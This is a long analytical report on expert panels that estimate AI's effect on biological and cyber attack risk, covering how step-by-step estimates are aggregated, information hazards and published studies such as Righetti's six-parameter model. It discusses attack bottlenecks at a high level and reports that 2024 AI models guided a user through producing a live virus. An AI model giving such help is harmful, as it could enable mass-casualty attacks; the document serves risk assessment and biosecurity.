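All of these rules can go wrong when an attack has several steps. Suppose an attack has two steps, and both experts think that attackers have a 9% chance of completing the whole attack.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Expert B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Mean, median or log-odds of each step, then multiply | 50% | 50% | 25% |

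The combined estimate of the total is nearly three times higher than the total the experts agree on. The experts also agree that the attack has one severe bottleneck, but neither step looks like one in the combined row. Based on that row, perfecting either step would seem to double the attacker's chances, although each expert believes that perfecting one of them would raise the chances tenfold.

The error arises because each expert is optimistic about one step and pessimistic about the other. If one expert had said 90% for both steps and the other 10% for both, their totals would be 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Multiplying the step averages would still give 25%, which is now too low. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two answers for a step and takes the square root, gives 30% for each step in the table and the correct total of 9%. But it still hides the bottlenecks, and it is inconsistent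 because it also gives a 30% chance of failure at each step, when the chances of success and failure should add up to 100%.

A better method is to sample one expert at a time. The computer picks an expert, draws a value for every step from that expert's own distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times with different experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* keeps each expert's estimates together in this way and mixes only the final results. In the example, every draw gives 9%. Performance weights are easy to include, since the computer can pick an expert with 83% of the weight in 83% of the draws. But each expert's weight must be the same for every step. One version of the classical model gives an expert more weight on questions where their range is narrow, which would again separate their estimates for different steps.

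Even a correct total can be a poor guide to a decision. Suppose A and B both put the whole attack's chance of success at 9%, and both think a new AI model would make step 2 certain to succeed. A's estimate for the whole attack then rises to 90%, but B's rises only to 10%. Sampling one expert at a time gives an average of 50%, more than five times the baseline, but neither expert believes that figure. A thinks the developer must restrict the model's help with step 2, while B thinks this would achieve almost nothing.

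Performance weights could favour A or B, but they would be a fair way to choose between them only if the seed questions tested knowledge of these two steps. If B scored higher by predicting national crime statistics, that would be little reason to trust B's judgment about which step is harder.

A single combined figure is enough when the experts agree about the bottleneck and differ only over how severe it is. If they name different bottlenecks, or if the right decision depends on which expert is correct, the organiser should report each expert's full set of estimates separately, or each camp's if several experts share a view. To find such cases quickly, the organiser can multiply the step averages and compare the result with the average of the experts' own totals. A large gap means the experts' answers to different steps are linked.

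## Running a panel on dangerous subject matter

When experts disagree about which step is the bottleneck, an organiser should ideally publish each expert's estimates for every step, along with the reasons. For a biological attack, these details could help an attacker decide what to practise and whom to recruit. But if the organiser leaves them out, readers can't tell whether the estimates are any good.

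An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads. Even a general remark can be hazardous if it draws an attacker's attention to an option. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) cites a 1999 email in which an al-Qaeda leader wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple such weapons were to make. One email can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to review broad statements as well as technical ones.

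### Where the hazards arise

| Part of the elicitation | Why the panel wants detail | How the detail could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Question | All the experts picture the same situation | A complete scenario is an outline of an attack |
| Written reasons | Other experts can find mistakes | An explanation of why people fail can tell them what to correct |
| Discussion | Experts combine what they know | Specialists may work out something that none of them knew alone |
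| Published result | Defenders learn which steps matter | Attackers learn the same thing |

The discussion needs particular care because the usual techniques encourage people to think of new possibilities. In the IDEA protocol, the facilitator asks what could make the true value very high. If that value is an attacker's chance of success, the question leads a room of specialists to think of ways past an obstacle. It is safer to ask how much the estimate depends on the attacker's time, money or training.

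### Writing the question

The organiser should first check how much detail the decision requires. Bakerlee and Alexanian argue that learning about a specific biological threat often wouldn't change defenders' priorities, because measures such as cleaner indoor air and adaptable vaccines work against many threats. A government choosing between such measures may need only an estimate of the total risk. An AI developer deciding which ability to restrict needs a separate estimate for each one, but broad categories such as planning and laboratory skill may be enough.

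Much of the ambiguity in a question is about the attacker. The organiser can usually describe the attacker exactly without giving any instructions, and can keep the task abstract. For example, the organiser could ask how many of 100 science graduates with no laboratory experience would, within eight weeks, complete a task that trained technicians get right on half of their first attempts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the survey that linked epidemic risk to AI's score on a troubleshooting test. That survey took a similar approach, asking 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about thirteen scenarios involving AI capabilities. In one, AI enabled a certain share of non-experts to complete a laboratory task. Experts could judge how much this would change the risk without describing how an attacker would use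 the ability.

A broad description, like vague boundaries between steps, can create false disagreements because each expert may picture a different task. To measure this problem, the organiser can have two or three trusted experts answer both the broad question and a precise version. If their answers to the two versions differ widely, the broad question is too vague for the rest of the panel.

Harmless proxy tasks give experts something specific to judge. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, used this approach in the laboratory, and the trial with novices that Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict used a harmless virus. The panel then has to estimate how well success at the proxy carries over to the dangerous task. Suppose 20% of novices would complete the proxy. An expert thinks that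 40% of those people could also do the dangerous task, as could 2% of the people who failed. A novice's overall chance is then

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2% = 9.6%.

A harmless trial can test the 20%, but the other two figures still rest on judgment. Most of Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought that success at the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with success at a more dangerous task, and the trial could not confirm this.

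### Choosing people and keeping records

Anterola and colleagues want biological panels to include people who can interpret tests of AI models, specialists in biological weapons and people who work in biodefence. Few of them need to see the whole scenario, so the organiser can reduce the risk of a leak by giving each group only the steps it knows about. If each person with full access has an independent 2% chance of leaking the scenario, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with twelve people and 8% with four.

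Dividing the material among experts makes their estimates harder to combine. Experts on a later step need to know who reaches it, so the organiser might tell them that 20 of 100 groups remain and that most have some training, without saying what those groups did. But if different people estimate different steps, nobody estimates all of them, and the organiser needs complete sets of estimates to keep averages from hiding a bottleneck. At least a few vetted experts should therefore estimate the whole pathway.

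The organiser should vet experts before sending them detailed questions. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a comparable check for researchers who want access to restricted data and methods from a study. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use to a non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.

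The organizers then brief the panel on which subjects to avoid and how much detail to put in written reasons. The briefing should include harmless examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, because specialists can forget how much of their routine knowledge is new to outsiders.

Experts have to consent in two stages, because they can't see the detailed questions until they have agreed to keep them confidential. The first description of the study can be general, but it should state who will read their answers, whether they will be named, what they may publish themselves and whether a government could demand the records. After seeing the questions, they should be free to withdraw.

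Drafts, chat messages and automatic meeting transcripts may contain more dangerous detail than the final report. The organiser should turn off any recording the study doesn't need, store names separately from answers and limit who can open the files. Deleting everything afterwards would protect best against theft, but an independent reviewer needs the evidence, so keeping one protected copy until a fixed deletion date is a reasonable compromise.

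### When someone reveals something new

An expert may mention a dangerous idea that nobody else in the meeting has heard. Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest interrupting, switching to a historical example, or changing the subject without comment if an objection would draw attention to the idea. They wrote this advice for people fairly new to biosecurity. Experts are more likely to notice why the subject changed, so the facilitator should warn them at the start that some discussions will end without an explanation.

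The organiser also needs to choose in advance who will decide what happens to the idea. If 25 people independently discover a dangerous fact and 24 keep quiet, the last can still spread it irreversibly. Bakerlee and Alexanian therefore advise people to consult others before acting, and ask them to leave sensitive details out of forms and emails. For a panel, this means naming a contact beforehand, keeping the idea out of the shared notes and having a few experienced people decide whether anyone else should know.

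Sometimes an organiser should share dangerous information with a few specialists. Bakerlee and Alexanian give a deliberately contrived example of a weapon design that will become widely known in ten years and will add 5 percentage points to the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. Publicising it today would lengthen the period of danger from 20 years to 30 and raise the added risk to 7.5 points. If the organiser instead told a few specialists, and they used the ten years to develop a defence that halved the yearly risk, the design would add only 2.5 points, provided that none of them leaked it.

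A panel's usual conclusions are much less dangerous than a weapon design. For example, specialists have written publicly for years that laboratory skill is a barrier, so a panel that repeats this tells an attacker very little.

### Deciding what to publish

Someone other than the organiser should review the report for hazards before release. Ordinary peer review can't replace this, because it tests whether the argument is sound, and a sound argument may be more useful to an attacker than a weak one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, commits on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page to publishing material on AI and biological threats only after careful review by experts in the field.

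The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes three levels of disclosure for tests of AI models. The last column of this table extends them to expert panels.

| Audience | What developers would share about tests | Equivalent for an expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question, general methods, participants' expertise, main findings, limitations | Procedure, number and fields of experts, overall estimates, limitations |
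| Trusted networks | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis | Exact scenarios, estimates for each step, edited reasons |
| Those responsible for fixing a problem | Specific model vulnerabilities, private datasets | New dangerous ideas that experts disclosed |

How much a developer discloses can depend on the results. Under the proposal, a developer that finds a dangerous ability might publish only the overall level of risk. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks such an ability, because outsiders need to check that claim and the evidence is less likely to be hazardous.

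Publishing reassuring findings in full and alarming ones in a sentence is sensible for a single report, but across many panels it would bias the public record, because researchers would have far more detail about the cases where AI made little difference. Organisers can limit the bias by committing in advance to publish a minimum set of figures whatever the result, such as the overall estimate, the range and the number of experts.

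SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is unusually open, with detailed results and a summary of the human experts' reasons. The team hoped that publishing numbers would help other experts pinpoint where they disagreed, but it advised against basing decisions on the exact figures. Openness is easier to justify in cyber because, as Bakerlee and Alexanian note, defenders can usually patch a software weakness once they know about it. Specific weaknesses in biology are often much harder to fix.

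Researchers can be open about biology too, at a coarser level. Righetti publicly rated how hard several broad kinds of barrier are to overcome, and stated how much experts agreed about each and how good the evidence was. He also provided an online calculator where readers can change his assumptions and see how the estimated risk changes.

The Forecasting Research Institute was more cautious in a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters. Bridget Williams and the institute explain in a post on the results that they kept questions about catastrophic and extinction risks from pathogens out of the main tournament because discussing them might produce information hazards. Forecasters answered those questions in separate surveys, without giving reasons. On other biological questions, including laboratory leaks and deaths from biological weapons, teams discussed their forecasts and wrote up the best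 arguments for high, middle and low estimates.

### What secrecy costs

The tournament shows how hard estimates are to interpret without the reasons behind them. Seven biorisk experts put the chance that pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100 at 1.01%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.012%, more than 80 times lower. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about several routes to disaster. Williams and the institute could only suggest that one group hadn't connected its overall estimate to its estimates for the separate routes, or that the experts had some other route in mind. A written reason from each expert might have explained the gap.

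Leaving out the reasons for an estimate is probably a bigger problem in biology than in cyber. There are so few past biological attacks to check an estimate against that the reasoning is most of the evidence for it.

Readers also need to know who was on the panel. After the post appeared, one reader asked where the biorisk experts worked and how senior they were, suspecting that the tournament had attracted people who were unusually worried. The team declined to give details, citing confidentiality. It did describe its recruitment channels and agree that its experts were probably more concerned than most, which was useful and identified nobody. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, similarly names its funders and partner institutions but keeps its contributing experts anonymous.

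Restricting the panel to people with security clearance can make the estimates worse. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) warns that some of the relevant biosecurity expertise may exist only among a few government actors. People in such a small group are likely to have read the same reports and trained with the same colleagues. If the errors of six cleared experts have a correlation of 0.6, the six provide as much information as 1.5 independent experts, while twelve people from a wider field, with a correlation of 0.2, provide as much as 3.75. The cleared experts may know things that nobody else does, but an organiser who recruits only them can't tell whether their agreement comes from secret evidence or shared assumptions.

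### Checking results without publishing everything

Independent reviewers with full access are the best partial remedy. They can read the exact questions and the experts' reasons, recalculate the results, and publish a short judgment on whether the reasons support the numbers. For the review to be credible, the organiser must not be able to veto its conclusions, and at least one reviewer should come from outside the cleared group. The public still has to trust the reviewers, but that is better than trusting the organiser alone.

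Tiered reports let more people check the work. Participants at a 2025 roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) suggested publishing findings for democratic accountability and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. Experts in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* wanted more specific measures of risk and ways to share information while preserving privacy. Microsoft's access system is a working example of tiered sharing. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the researchers and the journal that published their study withheld some of the information.

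If even edited reasons are too sensitive, the organiser can release the individual estimates without them. Readers can then see whether the experts split into distinct groups, but not why. To give a partial explanation, the organiser could sort the reasons into broad categories and report, for example, that seven of ten experts based their estimates mainly on laboratory skill and three mainly on the chance of detection, without repeating what any of them wrote.

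The strongest argument for restriction is that an organiser can release withheld information later but cannot withdraw it once it has spread. The argument for openness is that secrecy hides bad estimates as well as dangerous details. Peppin and colleagues found that many studies of AI and biological risk were speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency, and they could establish this only because the studies were public. A government that relied on a secret panel with the same faults might restrict useful research for no benefit, or leave a serious danger unaddressed.

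An organiser should publish the procedure, the mix of experts and the spread of their overall estimates unless there is a specific reason to withhold any of these, because they give an attacker almost no help. The organiser should withhold exact biological scenarios and the reasons behind step-by-step estimates unless whoever wants to publish them can justify doing so.

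## What biosecurity panels concluded

Most published panels on biological attacks have estimated the total risk without asking which step holds attackers back. A few asked about separate steps, mainly laboratory skill. Readers have to infer what the experts believed about the other steps from how their estimates of the total risk changed.

### Early estimates of the total

In 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar surveyed experts about attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Righetti, they put the chance of such an attack within five years at 50%, or about 13% a year if the risk was constant. A single figure for four kinds of weapon can't show how much of the risk the experts attributed to biological weapons, or what they thought made such attacks difficult.

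Crystal Boddie and colleagues' 2015 Delphi survey of 59 experts covered only biological weapons. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* reports that it asked about the most likely attacker and agent, whether intelligence agencies could anticipate an attack, and which defensive experiments were appropriate. The answers varied widely, partly according to the experts' backgrounds. Participants trained in biology often considered an attack less likely than other participants did, and those over 50 considered it more likely than younger participants did.

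The biologists may have worried less because they know how often laboratory work fails, or because they know less about would-be attackers. Separate questions about skill and motivation could have distinguished between these explanations. Because of this difference, a panel's organiser can also lower its median estimate by inviting more biologists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament found an even larger gap between groups on questions that were also about total risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that 14 biosecurity experts estimated an 8% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2050, while the superforecasters estimated 1.5%. The experts also thought engineered pathogens were more likely than other pathogens to cause a disaster on this scale by then, while the superforecasters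 thought they were slightly less likely.

### Three barriers in the GovAI report

Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, considers only attacks by one to five people acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation. Such attackers are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. Because the report leaves out states and larger groups, Righetti suggests treating its estimates as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. The report defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

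He interviewed specialists in virology, biosafety and national security, studied past plots, and used a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in connection with his report. From this evidence he identified and graded three "hard steps". For each, he described a test result that would show AI had made the step easier.

| Barrier | Difficulty now | Agreement | Evidence | Difficulty if AI passes the test |
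|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a suitable pathogen | Hard | Medium | Limited | Medium |
| Acquiring materials and planning the operation | Medium | High | Medium | Easy |
| Laboratory skill | Hard | Medium | Limited | Medium |

His interviewees agreed most about the operational obstacles, which they considered the easiest barrier. Many thought these much easier to overcome than the laboratory ones. This is the clearest ranking of steps in any of these studies, but it comes from one author's summary of his interviews. It also grades pathogen identification and laboratory skill equally, as "hard", with only limited evidence for either grade.

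The survey did little to settle the disagreement. Its experts and its superforecasters each split into two camps over whether a suitable pathogen is already known. Righetti gave the answers little weight because some respondents had apparently misunderstood the question.

The tests are demanding. For laboratory skill, a trial would have to show that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to complete the work within three months. For planning, judges chosen by the US national security community would have to give novices' AI-assisted plans an average of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 in a 2023 study. For pathogen identification, most judges on a similar panel would have to conclude that a team of experts had found a pathogen likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19.

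Righetti's interviewees thought no single step blocks every attempt, so he examined what would happen if AI passed several of the tests. In his main scenario, AI passes the tests for laboratory skill and planning.

### The six-parameter model

To turn these barriers into a risk estimate, he multiplied six numbers:

expected deaths per year = number of people × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic.

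The first number is how many people have the education and money to make an attempt, though almost none of them would ever want to. Operational success means overcoming the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as acquiring materials and avoiding detection. He estimated that an attack would have about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people.

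The other four numbers differ between groups. The arrows show how he changed them for the main AI scenario.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Share who try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

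(The report labels the operational figures as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but its totals only work if they are the share who get through.)

Multiplying these figures gives an annual chance of an epidemic of about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti's simulations, which include the uncertainty in each number, give 0.15% without AI (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with it (0.15% to 12.75%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

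In the table, the PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk without AI, although graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to one. With AI, the PhDs' share falls to about a fifth and the graduates' share rises to 60%. Laboratory skill is the bottleneck for graduates, so AI help with it matters far more to them than to people who already have the training.

Nearly half of the increase depends on an assumption about motivation. Righetti doubled the share of graduates and other non-specialists who try, reasoning that better odds would attract more people. With the old shares, the annual chance rises to about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. He rates the evidence on motivation as low and notes that experts disagree about it.

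AI's help with planning, by contrast, has no effect on the numbers, because operational success is the same in both scenarios. Righetti assumed that this help would roughly offset a drop in the attackers' average ability. The few graduates who complete the laboratory work today are probably unusually capable, and those who completed it with AI help would be less so. This is a reasonable guess, but a developer can't use the model to estimate how much risk would come from AI that helped only with planning.

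When he raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year because other bottlenecks limited the effect. When he raised only the share of graduates who try, to one per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000 a year. Raising both took expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

In another scenario, AI also passes the test for identifying a pathogen. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 because he assumed that the epidemics would be deadlier. Looking only at the chance of an epidemic would therefore understate how much this barrier matters.

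### What past plots and patience add

To estimate the chance of operational success, Righetti used a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of the 581 attempts it records, 263 (45%) succeeded. Among individuals who sought biological agents, 10 of 48 succeeded. He warned that such records probably overstate the success rate, because successes are easier to observe than failures. Other sources suggested higher rates. Studies of lone attackers found that between 21% and 76% had leaked information about themselves or their plans. If every leak led to failure, between 24% and 79% would still succeed.

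He also estimated how long attackers would keep trying, using the length of past plots, the survey and, as a rough check, studies of how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. He concluded that about half give up each time the effort required doubles. Of the people who put in a month of effort, about 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year.

Persistence matters because laboratory skill takes time to learn. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of completing the work after three months, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Righetti combined these answers with the rate at which people give up, and found that 85% of the successes would come from the minority who persist for at least six months. AI would have to help people succeed within three to six months, before most of them quit, to raise the overall success rate substantially.

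### How eleven reviewers changed the estimates

The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model in March and April 2025 gave a low and a high value for every parameter, for each group of attackers in each scenario. They then saw the result their values implied and could override it with an overall judgment. They could also revise their answers after reading a summary of the group's reasons. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on their forecasts and paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400.

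| | Righetti | Median of the six experts |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus | 89,000 → 981,000 | 75,000 → 350,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% → 1.05% | 0.2% → 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 → 14,000 | 5,000 → 7,000 |

The experts nearly agreed with him about the present, but expected much less from AI. Their median for the annual chance tripled, while his estimate rose sevenfold. Since they had read his draft first, the difference that remained is probably meaningful. (Their expected deaths rose by less than half because each figure is a separate median, and separate medians need not multiply.)

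Across all eleven reviewers, the median estimate of the annual chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The online abstract of Righetti's report presents these figures as his own conclusion, so quoting the abstract gives a lower risk than quoting the report itself.

The medians also don't show how sharply the reviewers disagreed. For several parameters, one reviewer's highest plausible value was below another's lowest. Uncertainty grew with each stage of the calculation. The reviewers' median range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people and about a thousand for deaths.

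### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The 46 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey included staff of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 78% had a doctorate. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, so most could judge more than one kind of barrier.

The experts' median estimate of the epidemic risk in 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that some of the other twelve scenarios raised the estimate by a similar amount, and that the 22 superforecasters gave similar answers.

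The scenarios therefore don't produce a clear ranking of barriers, and one comparison looks odd. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus, but at 1.5% if AI had matched virologists on a test, even though a test score is much weaker evidence of practical help. The experts may have treated the test result as a sign of rapid AI progress in general, or the difference between the medians may be too small to mean anything.

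Comparing the 1.25% with the baseline is more informative. Righetti calculated from the survey's medians that about 1% of science graduates would succeed at the laboratory work today. If that figure applies to non-experts generally, raising it to 50% would make them 50 times as likely to pass this step, but the experts' estimate of the total risk only quadrupled. One explanation is that they attribute very little of the present risk to non-experts. If non-experts account for 0.019 percentage points of the 0.3%, and everyone else for 0.281, then

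0.281% + 50 × 0.019% ≈ 1.25%.

One possible explanation is that non-experts cause only about 6% of the risk today. Another is that they account for more of it, but the experts expect other barriers, such as acquiring materials and planning, to stop most of those who gain laboratory skill. The experts may also have adjusted too little from their starting figure. The median answers don't show which explanation is right, but the first two imply that laboratory skill is not the only barrier that matters.

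The survey then asked about two protective measures in the scenario where half of non-experts could make a virus. The first would require the most advanced AI models to stay under their developers' control, with safeguards against misuse. The second would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing nearly 90% of the increase.

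Screening makes it harder to acquire materials, a barrier Righetti graded as easier than the other two. The experts' view of screening is consistent with his grade, since a barrier that is weak today may be the easiest to strengthen. American law did not require any company to screen DNA orders in early 2026, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, so the experts were judging a substantial change.

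However, the experts' answers may not reflect their views on screening. The question asked them to assume that AI had already enabled half of non-experts to do the work, and then to imagine safeguards that would deny non-experts some of this help. An expert who thought the safeguards would take the skill away could answer 0.4% without believing that screening achieves much. To measure the strength of the materials barrier, an organiser should ask about screening alone, with the attackers' laboratory skill held fixed.

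### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Experts disagree about laboratory skill partly because they disagree about tacit knowledge. Righetti most often cites two 2014 works for the importance of tacit knowledge, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* and a paper by Revill and Jefferson. These works describe techniques that people learn by feel, basic skills that take weeks of practice, and published instructions that leave out details or spread them across several papers. Some of his interviewees added that new students need months to carry out a procedure, even with supervision. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* concludes that, at least for now, AI can help less with such work than it could if the hard part were finding information.

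Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments place too much trust in tacit knowledge as a barrier to attackers. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a working bomb. They draw on this case and earlier efforts to write down laboratory procedures to identify what makes such technical projects succeed, and argue that AI models can put these elements into words. They then asked three models from 2024 to guide a user through producing a live virus, and report that the guidance was accurate.

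The case study shows that a determined person can acquire some difficult practical skills without belonging to a laboratory. But it follows someone who succeeded, and his work was chemical. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more people and money, yet it failed several times to produce biological weapons before it turned to a chemical one. Neither case shows how often an attacker with good instructions would succeed. The conversations with AI models don't show this either, because accurate instructions are only part of what a novice needs.

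The two sides also rely on evidence from different periods. Righetti reports the objection that many claims about tacit knowledge rest on cases from the 1980s and 1990s, and that equipment and procedures have since become simpler. In a 2018 report, the US National Academies considered the work achievable for someone with fairly common laboratory skills. These points weaken the older estimates of how hard the step is, but they apply with or without AI. If the work has become easier for everyone, attackers are more likely to succeed without AI, and AI has less room to improve their chances.

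Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models on biology, offered Transformer another explanation. People may call some knowledge tacit only because it involves more scattered facts than they can remember without years of experience to connect them. AI could supply that knowledge in words, but not manual skill. Panels could therefore ask about the two separately, for example by having experts estimate how many failures come from wrong decisions and how many from poor technique.

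Righetti thanks both Ouagrham-Gormley and Brent for contributing to his report, so his grade of "medium agreement" on laboratory skill draws on people from both sides. He took a middle position, that the work is hard for non-experts but not impossible.

### Attackers who choose another weapon

Some specialists think the debate over laboratory skill should start earlier, with whether an attacker would choose a biological weapon at all. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. She stresses that biological weapons are hard to make, and argues that they also serve most attackers badly because nobody can aim them or control when they take effect. AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it may not make biological weapons any more attractive by comparison.

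This argument counts against Righetti's assumption that the share of non-specialists who try would double. If AI improved all of an attacker's options equally, that share might stay the same, and his estimated increase would shrink by nearly half. The argument is weaker for attackers who want to kill as many people as possible and don't care whom, since they may see the lack of control as an advantage. Olvera reports her interviewees' reasoning but no probabilities, so we can't compare the size of this effect with that of the other barriers.

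### Panels published in 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the largest of the new panels, a Delphi study of 272 experts. According to Alsumaria's Arabic news report, *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the study was by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland and covered 24 risks. The experts estimated a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm would cause a catastrophe by 2030 with efforts to reduce the risk, and a more than 20% chance without them.

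Readers can learn little about biology from these numbers, because the category includes other weapons and a catastrophe meant either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses to convert deaths into money, a million deaths would be equivalent to $8.75 trillion, about 87 times the damage threshold.

The 13-expert Delphi study on synthetic biology, also published in 2026, did not collect estimates of the probability of success. Parry and colleagues asked for such estimates, but only for laboratory skill and for a trial with harmless tasks. None of these panels compared all the steps of an attack.

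Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed in early 2026 were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Trained biologists account for most of the risk in Righetti's baseline but not in his AI scenario, so the experts' view fits only the baseline.

### Where the studies can and cannot be compared

The two most detailed studies gave similar estimates, but they are not independent. Righetti's estimate rises sevenfold to about 1% a year, and the Forecasting Research Institute's rises fivefold to 1.5%. The institute's publications list Righetti as a co-author of its survey, he used the survey's answers to set some of his parameters, and the institute recommended his five superforecasters from among its participants. The two studies also defined the event differently, as did the others.

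| Study | Attackers | Harm | Period | Chance at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey (2005) | Anyone | Any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | 5 years | 50% |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | Anyone | An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | By 2030 | 1.22% |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2025) | Anyone | A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 | 2028 | 0.3% |
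| Righetti (2025) | One to five people | An epidemic kills more than 10,000 | 1 year | 0.15% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Anyone with AI-enabled weapons | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2030 | 12% |

The panels' estimates are hard to reconcile even when converted to annual rates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calculates that the tournament experts' answer implies an annual risk of about 0.18% up to 2030. That is 60% of the 0.3% in the 2025 survey, although the tournament asked about a disaster with at least 80 million deaths and the survey about one with 100,000. If both panels were right, more than half of all human-caused epidemics above 100,000 deaths would kill 80 million people or more. A likelier explanation is that the tournament's experts were unusually worried.

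Estimates for a single step are no easier to compare. Righetti cites a 2024 report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, in which twelve experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of succeeding at laboratory work and highly skilled people a 55–75% chance. The medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey imply about 11% for biology PhDs, and Righetti settled on 20%. Part of the gap arises because the 11% includes people who give up after a few months. In all three sources, training makes a very large difference, but the estimates of how likely a trained person is to succeed vary widely.

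Of the panels covered here, only Righetti's group of eleven estimated several steps for the same attackers, with and without AI. The members used three broad stages (laboratory work, operations and the start of an epidemic) and saw his figures before giving their own. A panel whose members began with private estimates and divided the pathway into more steps could test whether his ranking holds.

Anterola and colleagues proposed a similar approach in July 2026. Delphi panels would estimate AI's uplift at each stage, and a simulation would multiply the stages together to give a range for the attacker's overall chance of success. Developers would have to act once a chosen percentile of that range crossed a limit. Anterola and colleagues want the panels to train in calibration first. They consider it an open question whether, and how soon, AI will start to make several of the stages easier.

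## What cyber panels concluded

Unlike most of the biosecurity panels, the most detailed cyber study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, started from the individual steps of an attack. SaferAI modelled nine kinds of attack, but human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of them. For the other eight, SaferAI used a language model to simulate security experts.

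### The scenario that people judged

The human panel considered a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees and basic security. A group of about ten criminals with roughly $1 million encrypts the company's files and demands money to restore them. The group also copies the files so it can threaten to publish them.

SaferAI set the baseline itself and had one cybersecurity expert review it. Because there were few records, the team often multiplied rough proportions. It began with an estimated 700 criminal affiliates, who use ransomware supplied by larger gangs. It then estimated how many were groups of the right size, attacked companies like the one in the scenario, used both threats and broke in by the scenario's method. That left about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Three calculations of how many attempts each group makes in a year gave 150, 350 and 400, and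 the team settled on 200.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gave each attempt a 6.4% chance of technical success. At about $815,000 per successful attack, the ten groups would cause roughly $100 million in damage a year. As a check, the team scaled the groups' ransom income up to all affiliates and got $600 million, fairly close to the $813 million in ransoms that the research firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This supports the baseline as a whole but not the individual figures, because an overestimated chance of success and an underestimated number of attempts would offset each other.

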